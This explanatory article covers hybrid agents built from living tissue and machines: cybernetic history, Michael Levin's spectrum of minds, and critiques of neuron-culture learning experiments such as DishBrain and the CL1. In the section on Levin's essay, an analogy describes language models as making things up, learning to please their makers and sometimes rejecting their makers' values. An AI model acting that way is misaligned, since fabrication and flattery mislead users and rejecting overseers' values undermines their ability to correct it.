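# Hybrid agents of AI, living tissue and machines, and the idea of a spectrum of intelligences

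## What is a hybrid agent, and where did the idea come from?

A hybrid agent is a goal-directed system that combines living parts with machine or software parts. The living part can be a whole animal, a piece of tissue or a few thousand cells, and the machine part can be as simple as a drug pump or as complicated as a language model. In one early case, the biomedical engineer Thomas DeMarse and colleagues gave a dish of living neurons control over a simulated aircraft. The engineers set the goal of straight and level flight. Two electrodes stimulated the cells, one for pitch and one for roll. A computer converted the neurons' response to each pulse into a flight vector, compared it with the original and used the difference to correct the aircraft's course, according to the review *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*.

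Researchers first built hybrid agents to study how nervous tissue computes. Some, including the biologist Michael Levin, now expect these agents to make up part of future intelligence. Levin places them on one spectrum with animals, software and engineered tissue.

### Feedback, setpoints and goals

In this field, a system has a "goal" in a minimal sense if it keeps returning to the same state after different disturbances, which requires no wishes or foresight. A thermostat is a simple example. Its owner chooses a target temperature, called the setpoint, and the thermostat turns the heating on when it measures a temperature below that. As the room warms, the readings rise, and the thermostat turns the heating off at the setpoint. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Engineers call it feedback when a system's output affects its own input, as the heating here changes the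 temperature the thermostat measures next, and they call the whole arrangement a closed loop. This feedback is negative because the correction shrinks the error. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone too near its loudspeaker begins to howl.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) used a small calculation in *Design for a Brain* to show that a system's goal need not be contained in the system itself. He imagined a system that keeps adjusting itself until its internal variables stay between 0 and 10. It detects an outside quantity *a* only through a sensor, which transmits 5*a* − 20. That value lies between 0 and 10 only when *a* lies between 4 and 6, so the system ends up holding *a* within one unit of 5. If the sensor instead transmits 5*a* + 5, the same system, with nothing inside it changed, holds *a* within one unit of 0. This matters for hybrids because an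 engineer nearly always writes the translation between the tissue and the machine, and can therefore change what the whole system pursues without altering any cells.

Agency, in the broad sense, is the capacity to act toward goals, but many authors require more. In *Hybrid Life*, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) informally define agents as autonomous systems that act on their environment to fulfill their goals. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) tie agency to self-preservation, meaning that an agent regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself in existence. A thermostat is not an agent in this sense because it loses nothing when someone switches it off and on again.

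### Biobots, hybrots, organoids, cyborgs and chimeras

Several terms for mixtures of living and made parts are easy to confuse. A biobot is a small moving construct built from living cells. One example is the xenobot, which researchers make from frog cells and which has no motor or chip. An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue that grows from stem cells and reproduces some features of an organ. Unlike a biobot, it does not travel. A cerebral organoid, for example, can form layers resembling those of the brain's cortex. A neural culture is simpler than an organoid. It consists of living neurons grown in a dish, here on electrodes that can stimulate them and record their activity.

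A hybrot is a robot or simulated body controlled by living tissue, usually a neural culture. DeMarse's aircraft is an example. The neuroengineer Steve Potter, who led the early work on these systems, explained the name in a Georgia Tech release as "a hybrid of living and robotic components". A cyborg, by contrast, is an organism that keeps its own body and carries added machinery. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a cockroach fitted with electronics that let experimenters control it. The distinction is loose, and one classification they cite also counts mobile robots that carry insect antennae as pheromone sensors as cyborgs, although only the sense organ is biological.

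A chimera is an organism whose cells come from genetically distinct sources, such as the "geep" that embryologists produced in the 1980s by combining sheep and goat embryos. It is a hybrid agent only if someone adds a machine to it.

### Three ways of being hybrid

The simplest way to make a hybrid is to connect the living part to the machine physically, with wires or electrodes that carry signals between them. Hybrots and cyborgs such as the cockroach work this way. A hybrot's neurons can stay in their dish while the robot moves around elsewhere. Elowan, a potted plant, instead rides on a wheeled robotic base that can follow a light.

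An engineer can also design the space around living matter without attaching anything to it. The standard example is the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant single cell that spreads as a network of tubes. On an open surface it expands irregularly toward food, but when experimenters confine it to a graph, a set of food sites joined by permitted channels, it settles into short, well-connected routes between the sites. Solé and colleagues describe the network as tending to minimize a total across its tubes. Each tube contributes an amount proportional to its length times the square of the flow through it, divided by its conductivity. Flow into each junction must equal flow out, except at food sources and sinks. Electric current spreads through a grid of resistors by the same rule. Tubes that the mold reinforces conduct better and so add less to the total. Solé and colleagues call the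 mold and channels together a case of hybrid cognition because the route results from both the mold's growth and the channels. The mold does not calculate the route in any representational sense. They make a similar case for organoids on chips, which tend to stay shapeless in uniform surroundings but can form more organized tissue when a chip supplies controlled flows and geometry.

This use of "hybrid" is hard to limit. A rat in a maze also meets walls that an experimenter built, but few people would call it a hybrid. The slime mold is a stronger case because the graph contributes so much to the result, but the difference is one of degree. Solé and colleagues go further with xenobots, including the human experimenters, the AI design tools and the robotic equipment in one extended system. This seems a fair description of a research program, but it fits a single xenobot less well, since the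 software that helped choose its shape need not play any part in what it does afterwards.

Finally, separate agents can form a hybrid by steadily exchanging information, without sharing a body. Iizuka and colleagues, whose work Baltieri and colleagues review, showed live medaka fish a computer-generated companion on a screen at the side of their tank. A camera tracked the real fish, and a rule based on the positions of both real and artificial fish moved the companion, so each side affected the other's movements. Mixed groups of robots and cockroaches are also hybrids of this kind, as are people who work continuously with a language model. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish such interaction, which links systems that are already autonomous, from augmentation, which extends an autonomous system with parts that are not autonomous, like the wheels under the plant. Physical contact doesn't determine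 which category a hybrid belongs to, and whether a given robot or program counts as autonomous is debatable.

### Tortoises and the homeostat

In the late 1940s, the idea that one account of goal-seeking could cover both animals and machines took practical form in robots with no living parts. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots in December 1949, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Walter's first notion of a goal-seeking machine went back to a wartime conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who was then studying the aiming errors of air gunners. Walter wanted to know whether the richness of behavior depends on how many parts a brain has or on how they are connected, so he built the smallest system that could test this.

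*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes each tortoise as having two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch under the shell), two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes with relays) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor). In the dark, the steering motor kept rotating the front wheel and the photocell while the robot crept forward, so it swept the room in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering and set the drive to full speed, which carried the robot toward the light. If the robot drifted off course, the photocell lost the light, the steering restarted and the next approach began on a better heading. A very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, and the robot swerved away. When the shell touched something, the circuit changed from an amplifier into an oscillator, which made the robot alternately push and turn until it was clear.

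Each of Walter's tortoises carried a small lamp that went out whenever its photocell detected a light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection turned the lamp off, which removed the reflection and let the lamp come back on. The robot jigged about as this repeated, and Walter wrote that a biologist would be justified in taking such behaviour in an animal for self-recognition. The circuit would produce something like this behaviour, but Holland (2003) pointed out in *The first biologically inspired robots* that the surviving photograph is poor evidence that it did. The robot had a lit candle on its back to trace its path for the camera, and the candle was far brighter than the lamp. The regular track looks more like a robot approaching a reflection and bumping into the glass. Holland also judged that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the newsreel scene in which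 she drives straight home to recharge.

Ashby's machine, the homeostat, was stationary. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries in a square, each with a small magnet swinging on top, and reported Ashby's view that it "really thinks", at least in the sense that it takes action on its own. Each unit sent current to the other three. The currents moved the magnets, and the magnets changed the currents. With some connections the magnets settled at the center and resisted any push, but with others they swung to the side. Once a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a switch replaced that unit's connections with another randomly chosen set, and it kept doing so until the magnets settled. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations.

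This gave the homeostat a second level of correction. An ordinary automatic pilot levels an aircraft, but if a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, it will increase every roll. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the deviation triggered new connections, and would keep changing them until one set worked, provided the aircraft had not crashed first. Ashby tried the equivalent on a single unit by reversing its connection. In one run, three new settings failed and the fourth held. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fiber, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found a setting that was stable with the fiber in place, and became unstable when he removed the fiber.

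Ashby applied the same scheme to living things, from a microscopic pond creature to a rat learning to turn off a shock, and to the person who trains them. In one experiment he acted as the trainer of a homeostat, forcing one of its magnets to an extreme position whenever two others moved in the same direction. After two such punishments, the homeostat gave the response he wanted. Ashby insisted that the trainer is a working part of the system, because some of its feedback passes through him. This kind of loop between a person and a machine is close to what later authors mean by "hybrid", though Ashby did not use the word.

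### From the cyborg to Hybrid Life

*Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) proposed combining living and machine parts to adapt astronauts' bodies to space, instead of carrying an earthly environment along. It coined "cyborg" for a body whose added devices work with its automatic controls, without conscious attention. Its blood-pressure example has the same structure as the thermostat. A sensor reads the pressure, a controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference governs the release of a drug. The purpose was to free the astronaut from constant adjustments, "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The only working example in the paper was a 220-gram rat, photographed with a pump under its skin that injected a drug slowly and continuously. The pump alone had no sensor and no feedback loop. Other suggestions, such as a fuel cell to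 replace breathing, were even further from being achieved.

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote of "the space of possible minds". *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) takes this space to include minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every form of AI that people might build. This wider frame focuses on how different kinds of minds are related, and treats a hybrid as one more kind rather than an oddity between two categories.

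Potter's group built working hybrots in the early 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) described a robot the size of a coffee mug that slid around a meter-wide pen, controlled by rat-embryo neurons on a chip a few feet away. The article called it the first use of cultured neurons to control a robotic mechanism. The group reasoned that nervous systems evolved to control bodies, so a culture that receives feedback from its own activity should be more informative than one that receives only pulses chosen by an experimenter. In *Hybrots* (2004), Potter, DeMarse and colleagues described growing a few thousand rodent brain cells over about 60 electrodes and building equipment that could go from recording to stimulation in 15 milliseconds.

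One of their hybrots followed another robot around. The group had found that a culture's response to the second of two pulses grows when the pulses are less than 30 milliseconds apart and shrinks when the gap is 100 to 500 milliseconds. They converted the distance to the target into the gap between two pulses, and the size of the neurons' response into the distance the robot traveled. The robot then approached its target and kept a certain distance from it. The neurons did not have to learn anything, because the engineers had fitted the task to a dependable reflex in the tissue. A second hybrot, MEART, connected a dish of neurons in Atlanta to a drawing arm in Perth, Australia. A camera compared the drawing with a portrait, and the difference triggered new stimulation. Potter and colleagues put its artistic ability at "the toddler stage" and admitted that they had not yet demonstrated any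 of the cognitive traits, such as memory and thought, that had motivated the work. Bakkum and colleagues later got the arm to draw in a desired direction by adjusting the training stimuli, according to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*.

The annual Artificial Life conference, for people who study life "as it could be", held special sessions called Hybrid Life from 2018 to 2022. These produced more than 30 papers and abstracts on theories of agents, augmentation and interaction. Some contributors tested how widely the language of agency could be applied. Baltieri and colleagues modeled a steam engine and its governor as an agent and its environment, including "beliefs" and "goals". The equations worked, which is a reason for caution about what such equations establish. In 2020 the session organizers ran a competition to sort unlabeled movement tracks into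 living (birds and spiders) and non-living (robots and artificial chemistries). They barred machine-learning classifiers, so entrants had to commit to a theory. The winning program relied on the idea that living things move in similar patterns at small and large scales.

The field now called diverse intelligence, which studies problem-solving in any system, whether evolved, engineered or mixed, holds that such questions should be tested by experiment. Solé and colleagues, including Levin, describe its method as applying the tools of cybernetics and behavioral science to unfamiliar systems to find out where the tools give a practical advantage.

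## What does the proposal say about the future of intelligence?

Levin's Noema essay *The Space of Possible Minds* (2024), which has the same title as Shanahan's, opens by describing children in terms that most readers would take to be about language models. It describes them as problem-solvers that run on networks of electrical signals, make things up, explain things they do not really understand, learn to please their makers and sometimes abruptly reject their makers' values.

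He uses the comparison to argue that most worries about AI are old ones. Parents already produce agents whose values they cannot guarantee, by a process they do not understand, and their children may turn out smarter than they are. He also uses it to answer critics who say that AI systems shuffle symbols without understanding them. Children first babble, then match the speech patterns of adults, and only later build sentences that show a grasp of meaning. Even adults talk confidently about many things they know only from other people.

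A system that makes things up may still come to understand what it says, as a toddler does, but it can have a toddler's faults without being at an early stage of the same development. The comparison is even weaker for values, because an infant shares many needs and emotions with its parents before they teach it anything, and a program may share none. Levin grants that AI raises a few problems of its own.

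### The argument and its three kinds of claim

Levin has made the same basic argument in several essays and papers. Its steps are:

1. Each person develops gradually from a single cell, and there is no sharp point at which mind begins.
2. Living matter keeps working when engineers combine it with made parts, so they can in principle build something in between any organism and any machine.
3. A being's material and origin therefore stop being useful tests of what it is.

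He concludes that people, animals, software and every mixture of them belong on one spectrum, and that only experiments can show where a given being falls on it. People will also have to learn to live well with minds very different from their own.

Levin expects people to diverge into many hybrid forms within "the coming decade or two", with neural prostheses that add new senses or connect one mind to another. Robots, some containing human cells, would live alongside them. His forecast starts from insulin pumps and cochlear implants, which already exist, but he gives no costs or rates of adoption. His dates also vary. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues expected a wide variety of novel beings in "coming decades". In an undated interview with Thought Economics, Levin predicted that an ordinary neighbor would have some digital material in the brain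 within "a few years", and that the next generation would have wings and gills on demand. In *Artificial Intelligences* (2025), he simply calls the arrival of unconventional bodies and minds inevitable. He also thinks courts, which now excuse people with diminished capacity, will have to judge people with enhanced capacity, such as a defendant whose implant should have let him foresee an accident that nobody else could.

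Levin holds that words such as "life", "machine" and "robot" describe ways of relating to a system, not crisp, objective classes. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), he gives the example of an orthopedic surgeon, who does well to treat the body as a mechanical machine, and a psychotherapist, who does not. In his view, to call something a machine is to say which tools one plans to use on it. He considers some descriptions better than others, because people can compare how much each one helps them to predict, control or discover. Levin and Resnik apply the same standard to words such as "intelligent" and "goal-directed" in *Mind Everywhere* (2026).

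The ethical aim is synthbiosis, which Levin defines as the quest for mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings that evolve together. According to the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, GPT-4 coined the word for him from the Greek for "putting together" and "life". He wants the debate about AI to move from what these systems can do to how very different beings can care for one another. He would also welcome wiser and more compassionate successors to humanity, but synthbiosis does not require them.

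Some of these claims could be true without the others. Levin could be right about the word "machine" even if hybrids stay rare, and people could build many hybrids but treat them badly.

### What Levin does not claim

Levin does not claim that current AI has a human-like mind or is built on the principles that give organisms agency. An organism constructs itself, and its parts have goals of their own. A cell, for example, maintains its metabolism whether or not the body is looking for food. In cancer, cells disconnect from the body's electrical network and return to the goals of single cells. Today's AI and robots, by contrast, have what he calls a flat architecture of reliable parts with little agency. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), Levin considers it premature to say where any AI belongs on the spectrum, because nobody has a good definition of what true intelligence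 or an inner perspective requires.

He is equally cautious about confident denials. In the Thought Economics interview, he described experiments in which sorting algorithms a few lines long showed something like delayed gratification, which their code does not specify. He suggested that a language model might likewise have a kind of mind that is unrelated to what it says, since its makers force it to talk. On that view, a chatbot's statements about whether it has a mind cannot settle the question.

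Levin rejects the ideas that living things are computers and that chemistry fully explains them. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) notes that researchers can explore his hypotheses about how electrical signals guide the growth of bodies without accepting the broader philosophical claim that minds are everywhere.

### Can a gradual process contain a threshold?

A smooth process can still pass an important threshold. A microphone near a loudspeaker begins to howl only once the volume passes a certain setting, however evenly someone turns the knob. A brain that grows gradually from an egg cell could have a similar threshold, perhaps a density of connections at which its activity begins to sustain itself.

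Levin replies that the burden of proof falls on anyone who believes in a sharp transition. In the Thought Economics interview, he called a continuum the "null hypothesis", meaning the assumption that stands until someone produces evidence against it. The Levin Lab challenges people to trace their own adult mind back through childhood and the embryo to the egg, and say when it "winks out". In the lab's view, no stage that clearly has a mind is next to one that clearly lacks one.

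Nobody has met this challenge convincingly, but that shows only that people cannot find a line. A full head of hair differs from baldness even though no single hair separates the two. The null hypothesis is a sensible rule for research, but it is not evidence. Solé and colleagues, including Levin, acknowledge that continuum and threshold views both depend on assumptions about which features matter for cognition. They also report that known cognitive systems form clusters with large gaps between them. They attribute these gaps to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of current design, so a gap need not mark a threshold.

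Levin's position allows for thresholds more than his rejection of a "bright line" suggests. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* refers to major transitions in cognitive capacity, such as when a system that monitored only its own condition begins to monitor and respond to the stress of others. In the interview, he was also willing to name regions of the continuum. He and threshold theorists therefore disagree partly about how abrupt the transitions are, and a sufficiently abrupt one could matter as much in practice as a bright line.

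Threshold theorists, who tie cognition to particular structures or abilities such as a nervous system or the use of symbols, also complain that a generous definition makes cognition trivial. Levin does go very far in the other direction, granting even a bowling ball a minimal goal. He explains this with a roller coaster, whose engineer has to get the cars up the hill but can rely on them to roll down on their own. He thinks it is better to ask how much cognition a system has than whether it has any. This is consistent, but placing a system on the spectrum tells us almost nothing about it until someone measures how far along it lies.

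### What mixtures of tissue and machine show

Development connects a person only to an egg, so Levin needs cases between living and made things to put machines on the same spectrum. He relies on how much change living tissue tolerates. A simple electrical pattern can make cells elsewhere in a frog's body build an eye, and those cells sometimes recruit untreated neighbors to help. A 24-hour treatment can start a frog regrowing a leg, which then takes a year and a half. Butterflies retain some of what they learned as caterpillars, although metamorphosis largely destroys and rebuilds the brain. Clawson and Levin's *Endless Forms Most Beautiful 2.0* (2023) is about organisms that engineers have mixed or synthesized. Savulescu and Sawai (2023), in *Animus*, review experiments in which human brain organoids implanted in infant rats integrated with the rats' brains and affected their behavior.

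The eye, the leg, the butterfly and the implanted organoids involve only living material. They make it more plausible that tissue will accommodate electronics too, as it already does with cochlear implants, but they are only indirect evidence that any organism could be combined with any machine. A cochlear implant is also an easier case than many future devices, because it sends signals to a brain that can already interpret them. Replacing the part of the brain that interprets them would be a much harder test.

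Levin gives the example of a neighbor called George, whose brain acquires more and more digital material. Nobody would stay friends with George when his brain was 49% digital and then drop him as a machine at 51%. This is a good argument against classifying people by percentage, but it could still matter which parts George replaced and what the new ones did. An artificial heart adds more machinery by weight than a small brain implant, but the implant is far more likely to change how a person thinks.

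### Do material and origin stop mattering?

Levin has made this claim in weaker and stronger forms. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* says that composition and origin are "not definitive guides" to a system's agency. *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* says that the old questions about what something looks like, what it consists of and where it came from "no longer work" as guides to good relationships. Doctor and colleagues go further and say that decisions about moral duties cannot rest on material or origin. The first version is easy to accept, but the stronger versions need a reason to disregard composition and origin altogether, since an imperfect guide can still be informative.

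Levin's reason is that nobody has explained why proteins can support a mind and silicon cannot. He adds that evolution works by trial and error, which engineers can copy and combine with deliberate design. In one of his thought experiments, a shiny metallic visitor rolls out of a spaceship and hands you a poem it wrote on the journey. He asks what would entitle you to turn the visitor into a vacuum cleaner. This is a strong case against ruling out silicon in advance. But without knowing what makes proteins suitable, we also can't assume that silicon would be.

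A system's material clearly affects some of its abilities. The Levin Lab, for example, began its biobot work with ciliated cells because their tiny beating hairs could produce movement that researchers would easily recognize. Levin can answer that abilities depend on organization, which other materials could reproduce, as he argues about memory. Organisms keep reinterpreting their memories to suit new circumstances, whereas computers preserve stored information unchanged, but he sees no reason why other media could not work as organisms do. That is a prediction about engineering, and until someone builds such a medium, a system's material remains a fair clue to how the system works inside.

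Levin also treats origin as evidence of whether words reflect thoughts. He trusts that people's words usually do, because evolution ensured this connection, but he doubts that language models' words do, because their makers forced them to talk. If a person and a chatbot both say "I am in pain", their different histories give different grounds for believing them.

Researchers can test directly whether a system learns or solves problems, so they have little need to infer these abilities from what it is made of. Whether it has experiences is harder to test, and the Levin Lab itself says that consciousness cannot really be studied from the outside. Weak clues such as material and origin deserve more attention when stronger ones are missing. Savulescu and Sawai want functional studies to address the moral status of animals with human brain tissue, but this will work only to the extent that function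 is a sign of experience.

The old tests also need a replacement. Doctor and colleagues propose care, which they define as concern for relieving stress. By stress they mean the gap between a system's current and optimal states. The Levin Lab suggests that "human" could come to mean any being with a minimum capacity to pursue the well-being of others, whatever its genes or parts. Levin offers this only as a possible direction and says he does not know the right answer. One obvious problem is that newborn babies would fail the test.

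### Other views of a plural future

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues support a future of many kinds of mind for reasons that do not depend on developmental biology. They consider the standard arguments for replicating human intelligence morally unacceptable, and want AI researchers to create diverse intelligences that complement and collaborate with people. Their argument is about what people should build, so it could hold even if Levin's forecast turned out to be wrong.

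*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. A very capable system may fail at a task that looks obvious, and a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of abilities outside that test. This counts against reading Levin's spectrum as a ranking. Levin rejects that reading too, and says evolution can move in any direction among cognitive capacities, although his diagram runs in one line from a mechanical clock to a human being.

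Much of the opposition Levin reports is to the single spectrum rather than to the prediction that hybrids will multiply. Organicists, who hold that a living whole cannot be reduced to its parts, tend to like his extension of mind to cells and tissues but want a sharp separation from machines. Molecular biologists tend to like the engineering metaphors but object to the mental terms. Levin counts the philosopher Daniel Nicholson and the biologist Stuart Kauffman among the thoughtful writers associated with the view that living things are not machines. He replies that many who share this view never define "machine" and have no category for a cyborg that is half cells and half circuitry. Such a cyborg is a problem for anyone who thinks everything must be either alive or a machine. But someone could accept it as a mixed case and still believe that its living half contributes something its circuits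 cannot. Levin also attributes the resistance to fear and insecurity, but even if he is right, that would not show that the objections are wrong.

Another response is to add a category for synthetic and artificial life forms such as xenobots. The biologist Gómez-Márquez has proposed a new domain for them called Lithbea, according to *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*. Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) prefer to broaden an existing category. In *Biological Robots*, they argue that robotics is not limited to any particular material, origin or type of control, so a xenobot can be both a robot and a living thing.

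## What have living neurons connected to computers learned to do?

The hybrots of the early 2000s mostly used responses that their neurons already had. Researchers have since tried to make cultures learn, meaning that they improve at a task because of what happened on earlier attempts. The best evidence comes from very simple tasks, such as finding food on a grid of 36 squares. In some better-known results, including organoids that "read" Braille, only the ordinary software trained to interpret the tissue's activity learned anything.

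### How a dish of neurons plays a game

Most recent experiments use human neurons. Technicians reprogram skin or blood cells from an adult donor into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue, and use chemical signals to turn these into neurons. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) froze the young neurons after 30 to 40 days and thawed them when needed. They then put up to 200,000 on a chip and waited another 60 days for them to mature and connect.

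Such a chip has about 60 electrodes, which deliver small pulses of current and detect spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons send. Many of these experiments use the CL1, a machine made by the Australian company Cortical Labs. It keeps about 800,000 neurons alive and connects them to a computer. According to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, a CL1 costs $35,000, or $300 a week for remote access.

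The task in *Embodied Neurocomputation* shows how the parts work together. A simulated agent has to find food by following its smell. The software reduces the agent's situation to a single number, *x*, which is −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. This number sets the rate of the pulses that the electrodes in the middle of the chip deliver:

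rate = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (*x* + 1) / 2

When the pulse rate is set to range from 4 to 40 per second, the neurons receive 4 pulses per second if the food is to the left, 22 if it is ahead and 40 if it is to the right or behind. Three other regions surround the stimulated area, one for each move the agent can make: forward, left turn and right turn. The software counts the spikes in each region, compares them with the region's usual activity and makes the move whose region shows the greatest relative increase. To play well, the culture has to respond to slow pulses with activity in the "left" region and to faster pulses with activity in the other two.

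The software then stimulates the culture again, in a way that depends on how the move turned out. Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with food, so researchers need a substitute. The software sends regular bursts of pulses after a good move and pulses at random times and places after a bad one. The idea comes from the free energy principle, a theory that neural systems change in ways that make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the culture's activity should shift toward patterns that lead to regular bursts and away from those that lead to random pulses. The method could also work for a simpler reason, if random pulses just disrupt whatever connections produced the bad move.

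### Why encoding and decoding matter so much

The whole chain can be written as *y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*))), where *e* encodes the task *x* into pulses, *b* is the neurons' response, and *d* decodes that response into the action *y*. A change in any of the three functions can improve performance, but only a change in *b* is learning by the tissue, so a clean test has to hold *e* and *d* fixed.

The choice of *e* and *d* can also determine whether a culture appears to have any ability. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) at Dresden University of Technology tested this on a CL1 in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*. They shrank handwritten 0s and 1s to 16 pixels, to match 16 electrodes, and presented them to the culture. They first recorded its responses without feedback and trained a decoder to distinguish responses to 0s from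 responses to 1s. They then froze the decoder and added feedback, hoping the culture would adapt.

The best method encoded a pixel's brightness in the gaps between pulses in a short burst, and decoded the response from the electrodes that picked up the earliest spikes. It reached 91.9% accuracy before feedback and 95.6% with it. The other methods all did worse once feedback began. One that encoded brightness in the timing of pulses relative to a regular rhythm dropped from 72.7% to 52.5%, close to chance. With electrodes whose signals drifted, the burst method reached at most 83.3%.

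Little of the headline 95.6% accuracy therefore comes from learning by the neurons. The decoder could already classify 92% of the digits correctly from the culture's untrained responses, and software working directly on the images separates 0s from 1s almost perfectly. The gain of under four points comes from the best of 55 sessions with burst encoding, all on one culture, while the other methods had between one and seven sessions each. With four digits instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

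### DishBrain and the game of Pong

A simpler experiment made this field famous. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs reported in the journal *Neuron* that cultured neurons had learned to play Pong, a video game in which the player hits a ball with a moving paddle. They called the system DishBrain. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), a later paper on the system, explains that some cultures came from human stem cells and others from mouse embryos, to help ensure that the results would hold across species. Stimulation indicated the ball's position, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The culture received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Each session lasted up to 20 minutes.

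The review *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reports that the cultures adapted within minutes, but hit only slightly more balls than they missed. They still performed better than control cultures that received information about the game but no feedback.

Critics objected in *Neuron* in 2023 to the paper's claims of intelligence and sentience. The more modest claim that the neurons learned also needs more support than a comparison with no feedback can give. Feedback is electrical stimulation, so it might make a culture more active, which would move the paddle more and could produce extra hits by luck. Removing feedback removes both the stimulation and its connection to the culture's hits and misses, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. A stronger control would give a second culture exactly the same stimulation, but at times unrelated to its own hits and misses. If only the first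 culture improved, the improvement would depend on that connection.

Later work compared DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) summarizes this work as showing that the neurons learned faster when training data were limited. The ability to learn from limited data is called sample efficiency, and it has become the main advantage claimed for using living neurons as computers.

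### Finding settings that let neurons learn

*Embodied Neurocomputation* is the largest test of that claim so far. Zhou and colleagues used 26 cultures and more than 4,000 hours of play to look for encodings that allow learning. They varied six settings: the minimum and maximum pulse rates, the strength and width of the pulses, and two settings that control the speed of the game. With four options for each pulse rate and three for each of the other settings, there were 1,296 possible combinations.

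In the first stage, cultures played 30 steps with each combination. The researchers used the results to narrow the list to 64 combinations, which they tested four times each on different cultures. Some of these cultures played 150 steps in a row, while others played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests in between. Twelve combinations consistently beat the controls, which used simulated random spikes or recordings of a culture's spontaneous activity.

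The researchers also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning program that estimates how much reward each possible move will bring. With the same number of steps, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in the continuous game and 1.25 times as high in the game with rests.

#### What equal practice shows

Giving both learners 150 steps fairly compares how much each gains from a little experience. This matters for a robot that has to learn in the real world, where practice is slow and mistakes can be expensive. It doesn't measure how well they can eventually play, or how quickly or cheaply they get there. With 200 times as much practice, the DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score. It needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match their result, but a laptop can simulate that many in seconds. A culture took 6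 to 12 seconds per step, including feedback, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes.

The DQN was also a weak baseline for a test of fast learning. It had only eight units in its hidden layer, and it learned from each experience once, whereas a standard DQN stores its experiences and reuses them. A much simpler program might have done better than both the neurons and the DQN. The agent has three sensor readings and three moves, so a table of nine numbers would be enough to record what it needs to learn. Zhou and colleagues left out tables and fixed rules because these cannot capture the complex learning dynamics of neural networks. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of network, but the result does not show that neurons learn this task faster than software can.

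The budget also did not include the search for good settings. Zhou and colleagues tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN, more than seven times as many as they tried for the cultures, so the cultures did not benefit from a wider search. But the DQN search can run in simulation, while the cultures had to play in real time for thousands of hours.

#### Choosing 12 settings out of 1,296

If researchers test enough settings, some will look good by luck. If none of the 1,296 combinations had any effect and the researchers kept every one that scored above the 99th percentile of random play, about 13 would still pass. Most of those would fail a second test, so it matters that some of the settings still worked in the second stage, which used new cultures.

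The final 12 are also every possible combination of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two game speeds, with the other three settings held constant. Twelve chance results would be unlikely to form a complete set like this, unless the researchers chose the best values of each setting separately.

The second-stage games helped to identify the best settings, and the comparison with the DQN used top scores from those same games. These scores probably include some good luck, so the margin over the DQN is likely to shrink in a new test. The best check would be for another laboratory to run the 12 settings on fresh cultures without changing them. This would also address a conflict of interest, since the researchers work at Cortical Labs, which sells the CL1, and at Honda Research Institute Europe.

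#### What the cultures learned

The strongest evidence for learning comes from the study's controls and does not depend on the DQN. The encoding and decoding stayed fixed during play, so the software could not have improved. For the top 1% of settings, the share of moves that matched the smell rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth, while guessing would give 33%. Dishes of nutrient fluid without neurons showed almost no improvement. When the researchers reassigned the three regions to different moves in recordings of the best games, the improvement disappeared on average.

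The exception was swapping only the left and right regions, which preserved about two thirds of the improvement because the cultures had mainly learned when to go forward. They were much worse at turning in the correct direction. Nearly all of the improvement came in the last episode, and the share of correct moves was still 39% in the fourth. With the top 10% of settings, that share rose only from 35% to 42%.

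The cultures did better with rests than without them. This might mean some slower process of change continues between episodes, but Zhou and colleagues avoid calling it memory. They left only two minutes between trials with different settings, so effects of one trial may have carried over into the next.

### Braille, Doom and patterns in a mesh

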